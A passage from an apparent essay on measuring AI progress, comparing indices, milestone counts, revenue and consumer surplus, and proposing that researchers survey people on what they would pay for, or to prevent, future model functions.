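| Yearly consumer surplus from the new functions | $1.2 billion | $600 million |

Progress nearly stopped according to the index and the count, but was twice as valuable as usual according to revenue and consumer surplus. The price measures would also lag, because firms might take years to adopt the service, and by then other models, lower prices and better products would have added to the total. If the new function had been breaking into browsers, it might have earned almost no revenue, and only the count would have recorded it, provided someone had put it on the list.

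Researchers could combine counting and pricing by putting a price on each function on the list in advance. Each January, researchers would ask a sample of firms and households what they would pay for each function or, if it was dangerous, what they would pay to prevent it. When a model first performed a function, the count would go up by that amount instead of by one. Answers about products that don't exist yet are unreliable, but researchers could compare them with what people paid for the functions that did arrive, and use the comparison to correct the next year's answers.

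This wouldn't work for functions that nobody had thought of. Pachocki points out that people can't write a benchmark for an ability they haven't imagined, and the same is true of milestones. Researchers would have to add such functions afterwards and report them separately, because whoever chose them would already know what had happened. They could still compare one year's late additions with another's if the same panel chose them each year under the same rule, such as a minimum number of users or a minimum payment.
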